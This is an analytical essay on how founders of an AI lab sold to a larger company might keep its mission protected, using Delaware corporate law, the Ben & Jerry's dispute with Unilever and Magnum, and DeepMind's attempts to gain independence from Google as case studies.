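Founders who sell a lab can ask for terms that limit what the parent may do with it. Most of the terms below work better in combination.

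#### Outside shareholders

Suppose the parent owns 80% of the lab, and employees and investors own the other 20%. The parent can no longer merge the lab into itself under section 253, because it owns less than 90%. The minority shareholders together own enough to sue under section 367, and the directors can't treat the parent as the only shareholder they serve. But the parent still elects the board and has enough votes to drop PBC status.

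The parent also becomes a controlling shareholder, and the duties it owes the minority mostly protect their money. In *Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (1971), Sinclair owned about 97% of a Venezuelan subsidiary and made it pay large dividends. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed this because the other shareholders got their share. But the court held Sinclair liable for letting another of its companies break a contract with the subsidiary, because Sinclair had benefited at the minority's expense.

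By the same reasoning, the parent could probably insist on releasing the lab's model early, since the minority shareholders would share the profit. The parent would find it harder to take the lab's best researchers without paying for them.

When a controlling shareholder uses its power to benefit itself, Delaware courts traditionally require it to prove that the deal was entirely fair in both process and price. Since Delaware amended section 144 in March 2025, a parent can generally avoid this review by getting approval from either a committee of disinterested directors or a majority of the votes that disinterested shareholders cast. The Delaware Supreme Court had required both in 2024. A parent still needs both to avoid review when it buys out the minority entirely.

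Directors whom the parent elected can serve on the committee if they have no material interest in the deal and no close ties to the parent. The parent could therefore have a small committee of the lab's board approve a transfer of researchers, without asking the employees who own shares.

It is not clear how the fairness test would work in a PBC. *Terra Incognita* (2020) argues that courts can adapt it to benefit corporations. Alexander expected them to focus on whether the controlling shareholder had paid too little. If it had, and was also ending the company's PBC status, he thought a court might give part of the damages to workers or others affected. If the lab's stated benefit was to help humanity, the court would struggle to decide whom to pay.

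#### A share with a veto

Suppose a foundation holds one special-class share, and the lab needs the foundation's consent to drop PBC status, change its public benefit, merge, or sell its main assets. Section 151 allows the charter to create such a share, and the parent can't outvote it. The share can also prevent a merger under section 253, which requires the parent to own at least 90% of each class that would otherwise have a vote on the merger.

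The charter should mention mergers explicitly. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a class's right to vote on changes to its special rights did not give it a vote on a merger that would eliminate its shares. A parent could use a similar gap to remove the foundation's veto.

This veto would protect the wording of the mission, but not necessarily the decisions the lab makes under it. The parent could still replace the directors, and the new ones could release the model without changing the charter. The foundation could also ask for a veto over releases. But it would then need experts to judge whether a model was safe, and a parent would probably pay much less for a lab whose products it might not be allowed to sell.

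#### Directors the parent cannot remove

If the charter gives the foundation's share the right to elect three of the lab's five directors, only the foundation can remove them without cause. Anthropic uses a special class of shares in a similar way. In the example, the vote to delay the model would stand, and the parent could not drop PBC status because the board would refuse to propose it. The parent could still merge the lab into itself under section 253 if the foundation's share had no vote on mergers, so the founders should ask for that vote too.

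How well this term protects the mission depends on the foundation's choices. The parent could no longer overrule the board, whether the board was too cautious or reckless.

*Social Mission Impossible* suggests a weaker arrangement, in which the parent promises in the merger agreement to leave the subsidiary's board independent. Unilever made such a promise when it bought Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company known for its activism. The article also proposes a new fiduciary duty requiring a parent to help a wholly owned benefit corporation pursue the benefit in its charter.

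The article's main reason is that people who buy the parent's shares expect its subsidiary to take its mission seriously. That is plausible for an ice cream brand that advertises its politics. Investors in a large technology company are more likely to disagree about whether its AI lab should give up billions for safety. The proposal would also let the parent keep some control over activities outside the stated benefit, so the two companies could easily argue about what the benefit covers.

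#### A funding contract

A lab with independent directors may still depend on its parent's money. Suppose it spends $10 billion a year and has $2.5 billion in the bank. If the directors delayed a release by six months, the parent could accept the delay but stop funding the lab, which would run out of money after three months. A contract could prevent this by requiring the parent to provide a fixed amount each year whatever the lab decides about releases. The contract should also cover computing power, since money may not help if the parent owns the computers and the lab can't quickly find others.

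Someone outside the parent's control has to be able to enforce the contract, because otherwise the parent could appoint directors who would agree to cancel it. It would be even safer for the parent to put several years of funding into a separate account when it buys the lab.

The amounts are hard to set. *Social Mission Impossible* warns that contracts are static while companies change, and AI labs have changed faster than most. In 2017 Sutskever thought that less than $10 billion of hardware might eventually be enough for AGI. SpaceX spent more than that on AI capital investment in 2025 alone. A lab with a contract based on Sutskever's estimate would have had to ask its parent for more money, and the parent could have attached new conditions.

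A company that asks for money late may have to concede a lot, as MPower did when it ran short of cash and gave its lenders control. An AI lab would be in a much stronger position if it negotiated its funding before the sale, while it could still go to another buyer.

#### A right to separate

The founders could also negotiate a right for the foundation or the staff to buy the lab if the parent stopped funding it or dropped its PBC status. The lab itself should not hold this right unless its directors are independent, because a board chosen by the parent would be unlikely to use it.

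Agreeing on a price would be difficult. Few foundations or groups of employees could raise the $250 billion that xAI was reportedly worth when SpaceX bought it. They might instead have the right to buy the lab for what the parent had spent on it. But the parent would lose the lab if it became very valuable and keep it if it failed, so few parents would agree without something else in return.

The lab might also have little left by the time it separated, because under *Anadarko* a parent is free to take value out of a wholly owned subsidiary until the day of separation. Once a dispute began, the agreement would therefore have to stop the parent from taking the lab's researchers, computers or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model).

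### Whether the parent's directors could get into trouble

Campbell Soup bought Plum Organics, a maker of organic baby food, in 2013. When Delaware's PBC law took effect that August, Campbell became the only listed American company with a wholly owned PBC. *With the Emergence of Public Benefit Corporations, Directors of Traditional For-profit Companies* (2014) discusses Campbell and warns that the different purposes of a parent and its PBC could expose the parent's directors to a new kind of liability. The parent's shareholders might ask a court to stop the directors from buying or investing in a PBC. Other investors might buy the parent's shares just to bring a double derivative suit and make the subsidiary do more for the public.

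The risk seems small for an ordinary purchase. The business judgment rule protects directors who buy a company for a commercial reason, and a baby food brand may be worth more if customers trust it. The parent's directors can also drop the subsidiary's PBC status if it becomes too expensive, which makes the status easy to defend to shareholders but weak protection for the mission.

The parent's directors lose that defence if they accept terms that really bind the parent, so they need a good business reason when they sign. Suppose a lab would be worth $60 billion to the parent without restrictions, but only $45 billion with a veto, independent directors and guaranteed funding. The founders want $35 billion and will sell only with the restrictions. The parent's shareholders can still expect to gain $10 billion, so its directors can easily justify the deal.

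If the founders would have sold for the same price without the restrictions, the parent's directors would have given up another $15 billion for nothing. They could argue that the terms would help the lab keep its researchers or avoid expensive accidents. But if they said they had accepted the terms for humanity's sake and expected their shareholders to be poorer, they would be taking the kind of risk that Craigslist's directors took in *eBay*. The founders can therefore make strong protections easier for the parent's directors to defend by refusing, preferably in writing, to sell without them.

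## A mission protected by contract in a subsidiary of Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, the founders of Ben & Jerry's, had used their ice cream company to campaign for progressive causes. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to limit its own power as a parent by leaving an independent board in charge of that mission. The arrangement held fairly well for about twenty years. Then the board made a decision that upset Unilever's investors, and the two sides have been in court for much of the time since.

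### How Unilever came to buy the company

Cohen and Greenfield couldn't simply refuse to sell. They held special voting rights, but *Social Mission Impossible* explains that the charter let the board abolish those rights, so the directors were free to consider takeover bids. By 1999 the share price had fallen by nearly half from its 1993 level of $33.75, and shareholders were suing to make the board get the highest price.

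Unilever (2000) offered $43.60 a share, or $326 million in total, for Ben & Jerry's, which had annual sales of $237 million. FoodOnline (2000) reported a joint statement in which the founders said they would have preferred to stay independent but hoped Ben & Jerry's would "continue to expand its role in society".

### What the merger agreement gave each side

Cohen (2022) gave a court a copy of the merger agreement in *Declaration of Ben Cohen*. The agreement provides for a board of eleven: the chief executive, seven independent directors, two directors chosen by the company Meadowbrook Lane, and one chosen by Unilever.

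The independent directors choose the candidates for their own seats each year, and Unilever, as the only shareholder, must elect them. Unilever can remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors request it in writing. *Social Mission Impossible* claims that Unilever still had total authority over who sat on the board and could threaten to remove directors who disobeyed. A sole shareholder normally has that power, but Unilever had given it up by contract.

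The agreement divided the main decisions as follows.

| Decision | Who has the last word | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Social mission | The board has "primary responsibility" | It must work with the chief executive |
| New products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark | The chief executive, subject to a veto by the board | A majority of the board must reasonably find the action inconsistent with the brand's integrity |
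| Hiring, paying and removing the chief executive | Unilever | It must first consult the founders, or directors who take their place, in good faith |
| Annual business plan | Unilever | It must first try in good faith to agree with the board and the chief executive |
| Other financial and operational matters | Unilever | It must not prevent Ben & Jerry's from meeting its obligations under this part of the agreement |

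Unilever also promised that Ben & Jerry's would give $5 million to its charity, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, and then donate at least $1.1 million a year to good causes, an amount that would rise with inflation and sales. After ten years, it could stop donating if the Foundation's work was no longer "reasonably acceptable to Unilever". Ben & Jerry's had to avoid large job cuts for only two years and keep substantial operations in Vermont for only five.

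### Who could enforce the agreement

The agreement was between two Unilever companies and Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever was about to own. Once the sale closed, Unilever had in effect made its promises to its own subsidiary. Those promises could bind Unilever only if somebody could sue on the subsidiary's behalf without Unilever's permission.

FoodOnline reported in 2000 that two board members could sue Unilever at Unilever's expense if it broke the agreement. Meadowbrook Lane had two seats, so this right may have belonged to its directors rather than the seven independent ones.

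The question of who could sue over the mission came up again when B Lab considered certifying Ben & Jerry's. B Lab (2011) waived its usual requirement that shareholders be able to sue, because Unilever, as sole owner, would have had no reason to do so. It also noted a "lack of clarity" about whether the board could sue. In place of that requirement, B Lab required Ben & Jerry's to undergo an audit in each two-year certification period and publish the relevant parts of the merger agreement. These steps gave the public more information, but the question stayed open for another fifteen years.

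### The first twenty years

The independent board had some success under Unilever. According to *Social Mission Impossible*, which relies largely on a complaint that Ben & Jerry's later filed, the company removed genetically modified ingredients, declared support for Black Lives Matter, and protested against Australia's opposition to same-sex marriage. The board also got its way when it disagreed with Unilever about closing a factory in Vermont.

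It is hard to know how much of this was due to the contract, because Ben & Jerry's customers liked its politics, so Unilever also had a commercial reason to tolerate them. The contract faced a harder test once Unilever began to lose investors over the board's politics.

### Sales in the occupied Palestinian territories

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories, after its board had investigated human rights violations there and voted unanimously to withdraw. Unilever at first publicly recognised the board's right to decide. When the Israeli licensee, American Quality Products, sued to keep its licence, Unilever and Ben & Jerry's opposed the lawsuit together.

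The decision was expensive for Unilever. Some American states bar public investment in companies that boycott Israel, and pension funds in Arizona, New Jersey, New York and Illinois began selling their Unilever shares. Other shareholders sued Unilever, alleging that it had misled them about the board's decision.

In June 2022 Unilever sold Ben & Jerry's Israeli business to American Quality Products, which could continue selling the ice cream under different branding. Ben & Jerry's board had wanted the product withdrawn from the territories altogether. Fortune (2022) reported that the board voted 5–2 to sue Unilever, with the two Unilever appointees voting against. Unilever replied that it had the right to make the deal and that the deal had already closed.

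Each side could find support in the merger agreement. The board was responsible for the mission and could veto uses of the trademark, but that veto applied to actions by the chief executive, and Unilever made this sale itself. Unilever could cite its responsibility for financial and operational matters. The board could answer that Unilever had promised not to prevent Ben & Jerry's from meeting its obligations, including those to its mission.

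In August 2022 a federal judge in New York refused to block the sale while the case continued, because he considered the harm to Ben & Jerry's "too speculative". The two sides settled that December, before any court decided who was right. Ben & Jerry's later accused Unilever of failing to make two payments the settlement required, $2.5 million to Ben & Jerry's and $2 million to support Palestinian almond farmers.

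*Social Mission Impossible* doubts that the contract would have protected the mission even if the case had gone to trial. One reason is the cost of litigation. Courts often dismiss claims against directors early, but contract disputes tend to last longer, and a parent can usually afford a long case better than its subsidiary can.

### Public statements and the chief executive

Ben & Jerry's and its independent directors sued Unilever again in November 2024, accusing it of blocking their statements about the war in Gaza. They later accused Unilever of suppressing planned criticism of Donald Trump and ousting a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

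Unilever said it took no side on Gaza. Its chief executive, Hein Schumacher, said earlier in 2024 that Ben & Jerry's had an independent board and "sometimes they give their views" (Fortune, 2024). The lawsuit alleged that Unilever was not neutral, since it had donated to Israeli organisations and taken a position on Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The merger agreement does not clearly settle the dispute over statements. It lets the board block marketing that would damage the brand, but that power does not extend to publishing statements over the parent's objection. The board had to rely on its "primary responsibility" for a social mission that could evolve, and the parties could easily disagree about whether that covered a foreign war.

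The agreement is clearer about the chief executive, whom Unilever could dismiss for any reason as long as it first consulted the committee in good faith. If Unilever had failed to do so, the board could at most have demanded a proper consultation, after which Unilever could still have dismissed him.

### How Magnum changed the board

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Greenfield had resigned in protest that September, saying that the independence Unilever had guaranteed was gone.

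Magnum introduced a new code of conduct and a nine-year limit on directors' service, including years already served. The limit ended the terms of three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, who had joined the board in 2008. By late January 2026, six of the eight directors had left, and the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

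Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition* reports Magnum's defence that it did not remove any directors, but that they had become "ineligible", some because of the term limit and others because of alleged misconduct. Magnum has some support for the conduct rules, because the merger agreement required every director to follow Unilever's code of business conduct. Its case for the term limit looks weaker, because the clause on elections does not limit how many one-year terms a director may serve. A promise not to remove directors also gives them little protection if the parent can write a new rule that they already fail.

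Magnum also stopped funding the Foundation, which then got a court's permission to join the lawsuit, according to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Magnum said it remained committed to funding the Foundation and called its board changes standard corporate governance.

### The August 2026 ruling

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of another. The dismissed claims included those about political statements, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that he found that under the "plain meaning" of the merger agreement, neither the independent directors nor the Foundation could sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf, even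 over the appointment and removal of directors.

The ruling therefore depended largely on who could bring the claims, and it leaves open whether Unilever censored the company. Castel let the directors sue in their own name over the settlement payments and challenge the new eligibility rules. They could still win on the term limit. He also replaced Unilever with Magnum as the main defendant.

As the judge read it, the agreement made the independent directors responsible for the mission but did not give them the company's right to enforce it. That is a serious defect in a contract with a parent company, and better drafting could have avoided it.

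### Who sits on the board now

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's (2026) announced three new independent directors: Michael McAfee, Eva Schulte and the civil rights lawyer Nora Benavidez. The chief executive, Jochanan Senf, also has a seat, and in January the board had one other director with links to the parent. If nobody else has joined or left, the board has five members, compared with the eleven in the merger agreement.

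Cohen says Magnum appointed the three without authority. A Ben & Jerry's spokeswoman said Magnum had nothing to do with the appointments, according to Nieuws.nl's *Oprichter Ben & Jerry's niet blij met nieuwe directeuren ijsmerk*. The dispute is difficult to resolve because, under the merger agreement, the independent directors in office are to fill vacancies among themselves. Once they had all gone, nobody clearly had the right to choose their successors.

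Wells-Spackman (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* that Ben & Jerry's also plans to replace the Foundation entirely. Cohen has asked Magnum to sell the brand to investors who share its values and has threatened a boycott. The founders were still trying to separate the brand from Magnum when the group published its third-quarter results, according to RetailDetail's *L'été prolongé fait sonner la caisse chez Magnum*.

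Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation in California. In September Magnum filed counterclaims in the New York case, accusing her of breaching her fiduciary duties. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) describes allegations that she was abusive, appointed friends to the board, and channelled about $350,000 from the Foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer called this a campaign of intimidation over her support for Palestinian rights, and said Unilever executives had once dismissed such allegations as slander.

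No court has ruled on the counterclaims, but they raise a fair objection to the structure. The independent directors picked their own successors, and only they could ask for one of them to be removed. If such directors behaved badly, a parent that kept its promises could do very little. Founders who want a board that the parent can't control need to decide who else can hold that board to account.

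### What the contract did and didn't prevent

The contract made it much harder for Unilever to take over the board. In an ordinary wholly owned subsidiary, a parent that disliked the 2021 decision could have replaced the directors the same day. Unilever instead left them in place, sold the Israeli business, and later settled with them. The independent directors stayed in the majority for 25 years, which is longer than most AI labs have existed.

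The contract didn't stop Unilever from using the powers it had kept. If the board of Ben & Jerry's decided that the company should leave a market, Unilever could sell the business there to someone who would stay. Unilever also had the last word on the budget and chose the chief executive who carried out the mission the board set. When they disagreed, the board had to persuade a judge to stop Unilever, which could usually go ahead in the meantime.

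Cohen says the brand has been silent when people most needed it to speak, but its recent campaigns make that hard to accept in full. A spokesperson said in Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026) that Ben & Jerry's had recently taken stands on immigration enforcement and voting rights, and it had promoted a new flavour in Washington with the slogan "Fudge Fascism". The founders have a stronger complaint about who decides what the brand says, since a company can keep making political statements after its parent has gained control over which ones it makes.

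### How far the comparison with an AI lab goes

Suppose an AI lab's founders copied the agreement and gave an independent board primary responsibility for safety. If the board delayed a model, the parent could appoint a chief executive who opposed the delay, and it could cut the lab's computing budget in the next annual plan. It might also sell the model rights to a company that would release it, much as Unilever sold Ben & Jerry's Israeli business.

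The parent would also have far more reason to do so. Funding for the Ben & Jerry's Foundation started at around $1 million a year, and the disputed settlement payments come to $4.5 million, while delaying the model in the earlier example would cost $2 billion. Unilever tolerated Ben & Jerry's independent board for two decades partly because it cost little. A technology company might lose patience the first time such a board delayed a product.

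A blocked brand statement is also easier to remedy than the release of a dangerous model. Cohen can still publish his own views if Unilever blocks a statement about Gaza, but directors who objected to a parent's release of a model can't undo the harm it causes. They would need a court to act before the release, and a judge who found the harm to an ice cream brand too speculative might well think the same about an accident that had never happened before.

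Even a good legal claim might be decided too late to help. The lawsuit filed in November 2024 took 21 months to reach a ruling on which claims could continue. An AI lab could release several generations of models in that time.

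## DeepMind's attempts to gain legal independence inside Google

The founders of DeepMind, a London AI lab, sold it to Google in 2014 and then spent years trying to loosen Google's control. Like the founders of Ben & Jerry's, they had negotiated special terms before the sale. They later asked for much more, including a new legal structure that would have taken DeepMind out of Google's ownership. The talks ended in 2021 without a deal.

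Much of the story depends on people who spoke anonymously. The main sources are the journalist Parmy Olson's reporting and Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. DeepMind's published accounts are better evidence about the resulting structure, but they don't cover the negotiations.

### The 2014 sale and the ethics board

Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Hodson (2019), in *DeepMind and Google*, reported that Google paid $600 million for it in January 2014. Hassabis did not need to sell, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and he planned to fund its research by making games. But Google could give him far more money and computing power. He had spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would let DeepMind operate separately.

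Google also promised to set up an ethics board. The only detailed description of the board's powers comes from one unnamed person familiar with the sale, who told Hodson that the two sides had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. This person said the agreement gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind managed to create it. A second unnamed source said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer Hodson's detailed questions about the agreement, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

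If the first source was right, the founders had won control over AGI, the most valuable thing their lab might ever make. But somebody would have had to decide when DeepMind's technology counted as AGI. Google would have had a strong reason to say that it didn't yet, because the agreement as Hodson describes it would have left Google free to use everything else.

It is also unclear who could have enforced the agreement. If it was between Google and DeepMind, Google owned the other party once it bought the lab, so the founders would have needed a right to sue in their own names. Ben & Jerry's independent directors lost much of their case in 2026 because they could not sue on the company's behalf. Neither Google nor DeepMind published the agreement, so outsiders can't check whether the lawyers who drafted it had dealt with this problem.

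### What happened to DeepMind Health

The history of another DeepMind oversight body is better documented. In February 2016 Suleyman started DeepMind Health, a division that built an app called Streams to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. The work required sensitive medical records, so he set up an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology.

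One panel member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017. People familiar with the matter told Hodson that Bracken considered the panel window-dressing, and that Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, defended it, saying its members owed no duty of confidentiality and could criticise DeepMind openly.

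In November 2018 Google created a health division, and five days later the companies announced that DeepMind Health would move into it. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that nobody would ever link patients' data with Google's accounts, products or services, and critics thought the move broke that promise. DeepMind replied that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent and that Google could not use the data for its other products.

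The hospitals had more power than the panel because they were outside parties with contracts they could refuse to transfer. The panel could object publicly but apparently could not stop the move. Hodson wrote that Google had otherwise interfered little with DeepMind, and a health app was far from DeepMind's main research. Still, the episode gave the founders a reason to want protection that did not depend on Google's restraint.

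### The proposal for a separate company under Alphabet

In 2015 Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, which would own Google and several smaller businesses. One proposal was to make DeepMind a separate company under Alphabet rather than part of Google.

Making DeepMind an Alphabet subsidiary outside Google might have protected its researchers from Google's product managers, who would have had to negotiate for their help. It would have done much less to protect a public mission, because Alphabet would still have owned the shares, chosen the directors and been able to move DeepMind back into Google at any time.

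### The global interest company

The founders' more ambitious proposal was to turn DeepMind into what they called a "global interest company", a category that does not exist in British law. The name resembles "community interest company", a British form for social enterprises that has its own regulator and restricts what owners can take out. The founders planned to set up the global interest company as a company limited by guarantee, a form that charities and clubs often use.

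A company limited by guarantee has members instead of shareholders, like a nonstock corporation in Delaware. Each member promises to pay a small sum, often £1, if the company closes with unpaid debts. The planned DeepMind company would have paid no dividends, and any surplus could have gone back into research.

This legal form does not by itself make a company independent, because its members have much the same powers as shareholders. Under the UK Companies Act 2006, they can remove a director by a simple majority and amend the company's articles, its main governing document, with 75% of the votes. If Google had been the only member, it would have had as much control over the new company as it had over the old one.

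The membership and the board would therefore have mattered more than the lack of shares. If Google, DeepMind's staff and a group of outsiders had each chosen three of nine directors, Google would have needed the support of at least two of the other six to order the release of a new AI model, and DeepMind's staff would have needed outside support to block it. The outsiders would usually have decided any serious dispute between the other two groups, so the founders would have needed a way to keep choosing good outsiders.

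The articles could also have set stricter conditions for changing their terms than the usual 75% vote. But the Companies Act lets members override these protections if they all agree, so a sole member can always rewrite the articles. If a company has several members, the protections can give one of them an effective veto.

Google would have needed contracts to get anything back from the new company. It could have asked for a licence, perhaps an exclusive one, to use DeepMind's technology in its products in return for continuing to pay for the research. A wider licence would have made DeepMind less independent in practice, because a board that controlled AGI research but had to hand every result to Google would have had little say over how anyone used those results.

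The founders could not make the change without Google, which owned DeepMind's shares and, through them, its research and contracts. The Companies Act provides no direct way to convert a company with shares into a company limited by guarantee, so the founders would have had to set up a new company and move the business into it. Google's directors would also have had to explain to shareholders why they were giving up a lab that had cost $600 million.

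### The plan to raise $5 billion

The founders had a better chance of persuading Google to give DeepMind legal independence if they could fund its research without Google's money. According to Mallaby's biography, in late 2016 they planned to raise $5 billion in pledges from outside donors and investors. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, reportedly offered $1 billion.

Five billion dollars was a lot of money compared with DeepMind's costs at the time. Hodson reported that in 2017 DeepMind charged other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services and lost £282 million, so it must have spent roughly £340 million. At that rate, $5 billion, then worth about £4 billion, would have lasted almost twelve years.

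The money would not have lasted that long in practice. DeepMind's main British company spent £1.1 billion in 2024, and at that rate the whole sum would have run out in less than four years. An independent DeepMind would probably have had to look for more money within a few years, much as OpenAI did, and the new investors would have wanted something in return.

The founders also could not have used the pledges to buy DeepMind unless Google was willing to sell. The pledges would have been useful mainly as a threat, because the founders could have left, started a new lab with the money and invited their researchers to follow. Hodson thought the staff's loyalty to Hassabis gave Hassabis considerable power over Google, because Google would rather have the staff at DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple.

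Google had ways to answer the threat. The founders would have had to leave behind DeepMind's existing research and Google's computers, and if they left too early they would also have lost part of their payment from the sale. By early 2019 they were approaching the date when they could leave with the full payment, and a source close to the company told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed that date back by two years.

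Sundar Pichai, who became Google's chief executive in 2015, objected that AI was central to Google's products. This was a serious objection to any form of independence. Alphabet could let go of a business that had little to do with the rest of the group, but Google expected to use AI in its search engine and much else, and an independent board might one day have refused to supply it. Google also stood to lose more from DeepMind's independence as the lab's research improved.

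### The end of the talks in 2021

DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that its talks with Google about gaining more independence had ended, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Olson, which The Verge summarised in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. People familiar with the founders' plans told Olson that the founders had proposed giving DeepMind the same legal structure as a nonprofit because they did not think a single company should control powerful AI. Google replied that this made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind, which had lost £477 million in 2019.

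DeepMind confirmed on the record that there were talks about its structure. A spokesperson said the company had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" and was proud to have both "operational autonomy" and Alphabet's full support. But structures "within" Alphabet don't quite fit a plan to end Alphabet's ownership, and the spokesperson did not explain why the talks had failed.

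Olson also reported that Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives, would oversee DeepMind's future work. If her report is right, Google ended up with far more power over DeepMind's ethics than the 2014 agreement was apparently meant to give it. It is not known whether Google cancelled that agreement, replaced it, or left it in force to apply if DeepMind builds AGI.

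### Who owns DeepMind

DeepMind's main British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, has only one share, with a face value of a hundredth of a penny. According to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, another British company, DeepMind Holdings Limited, owns that share. Google LLC is an intermediate parent, and Alphabet is the ultimate parent. The share carries one vote, so whoever controls DeepMind Holdings can choose the board of DeepMind Technologies.

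DeepMind's board had two directors in 2024, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, neither of them a founder. Management made the operational decisions and reported to Alphabet's board on business relationships, research collaborations and legal compliance. DeepMind's directors then received the same information.

The company also has very little that it could take with it if it left Alphabet. Other Alphabet companies employ all its staff, and the 2024 accounts list the failure of other group companies to attract and keep talent as a risk to DeepMind's business. At the end of 2024 it owned £176,000 of furniture and fittings, and it had written down its computer equipment to zero. If Alphabet gave the company's only share to a charity, the charity would still have to negotiate with Alphabet for the researchers and the computers.

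### What section 172 requires

Section 172 of the Companies Act requires the directors of a British company to do what they believe in good faith will promote the company's success "for the benefit of its members as a whole". A company's members are normally its shareholders, which in DeepMind's case means DeepMind Holdings and, through it, Alphabet.

While doing this, directors must have regard to a list of other matters:

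- the likely long-term consequences of their decisions
- the interests of employees
- relationships with suppliers, customers and others
- the effects on the community and the environment
- the company's reputation for high standards of conduct
- fairness between members

This list resembles the balancing requirement for a Delaware PBC but is weaker, because directors consider the community only as part of deciding what benefits the shareholders. A British director who thought a new AI model was dangerous could take the danger into account, but would still have to decide for the shareholders' benefit.

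British directors must also exercise independent judgment, so DeepMind's directors could not properly follow an instruction from Alphabet without judging it for themselves. That gives them a little more room to object than the directors of a wholly owned Delaware subsidiary, who must serve the parent. But the parent can replace them. The public can't enforce the list, because normally only a member of the company can ask a court for permission to sue the directors on the company's behalf.

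The founders could have used the second part of section 172. To the extent that a company has purposes other than benefiting its members, this part requires directors to promote those purposes instead. A global interest company could have stated its public mission in its articles, giving its directors a legal duty to pursue it. This duty would have been stronger than a PBC's, because the directors would not have had to balance the mission against profits.

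A company with shares can use the same provision, so DeepMind could in theory adopt this duty without becoming a company limited by guarantee. Alphabet would have to agree to write the mission into the articles, and as the only owner it could later remove the mission.

### How DeepMind reports on its duties

Large British companies must publish a yearly statement on how their directors have complied with section 172. In DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act* for 2024, the directors wrote that they had acted in good faith and considered stakeholders and the long-term consequences of their decisions. DeepMind used the same wording in its 2021 accounts and its 2023 statement.

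The 2024 statement gives DeepMind's mission as building AI responsibly "to benefit humanity and improve billions of people's lives". The directors gave no example of a company decision that this mission had changed. Under the heading about DeepMind's people, they wrote only that other Alphabet companies employed them. They also said that much of the company's engagement with stakeholders happened at Alphabet group level.

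The statement's brevity suggests that people other than the two directors bound by section 172 made the important decisions. Many subsidiaries publish similarly brief statements, and the brevity doesn't show that DeepMind's researchers were careless about safety.

### The 2024 accounts

DeepMind Technologies gets its revenue by selling research and development to other companies in the Alphabet group. The 2017 figures below come from Hodson, and the later ones from DeepMind.

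| | 2017 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from other Alphabet companies | £54 million | £1,527 million | £1,325 million |
| Staff and related costs | £200 million | £826 million | £1,012 million |
| Profit or loss after tax | −£282 million | £113 million | £174 million |

DeepMind's accounts show it going from heavy losses to a healthy profit, but its only customers were companies with the same owner, and the fees they paid included an agreed profit margin. In 2024 its revenue was about 19% higher than its administrative expenses. That difference reflects how Alphabet set its internal prices, and is almost no evidence of whether DeepMind's AI makes money for the group.

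The profit would not have made DeepMind independent either. In 2023 the company paid its parent a dividend of £175 million on its single share, which was more than that year's profit. It also puts spare cash into a pool that the group manages. Google LLC promised in writing to support the company financially for at least twelve months after its directors approved the 2024 accounts. Parent companies commonly make such promises to subsidiaries, but a lab would need a multi-year funding contract before it could safely defy its parent.

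### The merger with Google Brain

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis, who had tried for years to make DeepMind more independent of Google, became head of the combined unit, which develops Google's Gemini models.

DeepMind described the merger in its 2024 accounts as an "internal alignment of priorities" with no impact on the British company's operations. This makes sense if the merger mostly changed who reported to whom. The British company kept selling research to the group, while the unit called Google DeepMind grew to include researchers who had never worked for the company. By then, the company's legal form had very little effect on who ran the lab.

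### Governance in 2026

Google changed Google DeepMind's leadership again in August 2026. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported. Google did not appoint a new chief executive for the unit. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president and reports to Pichai, who now runs both Google and Alphabet.

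In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) quoted unnamed DeepMind engineers who thought the change would reduce the lab's independence. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. Both could be right for now, since Google can give the lab as much autonomy as it likes and later take it back.

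Hassabis's title of chairman gives him no legal authority by itself, because he chairs a unit within Google, not a company's board.

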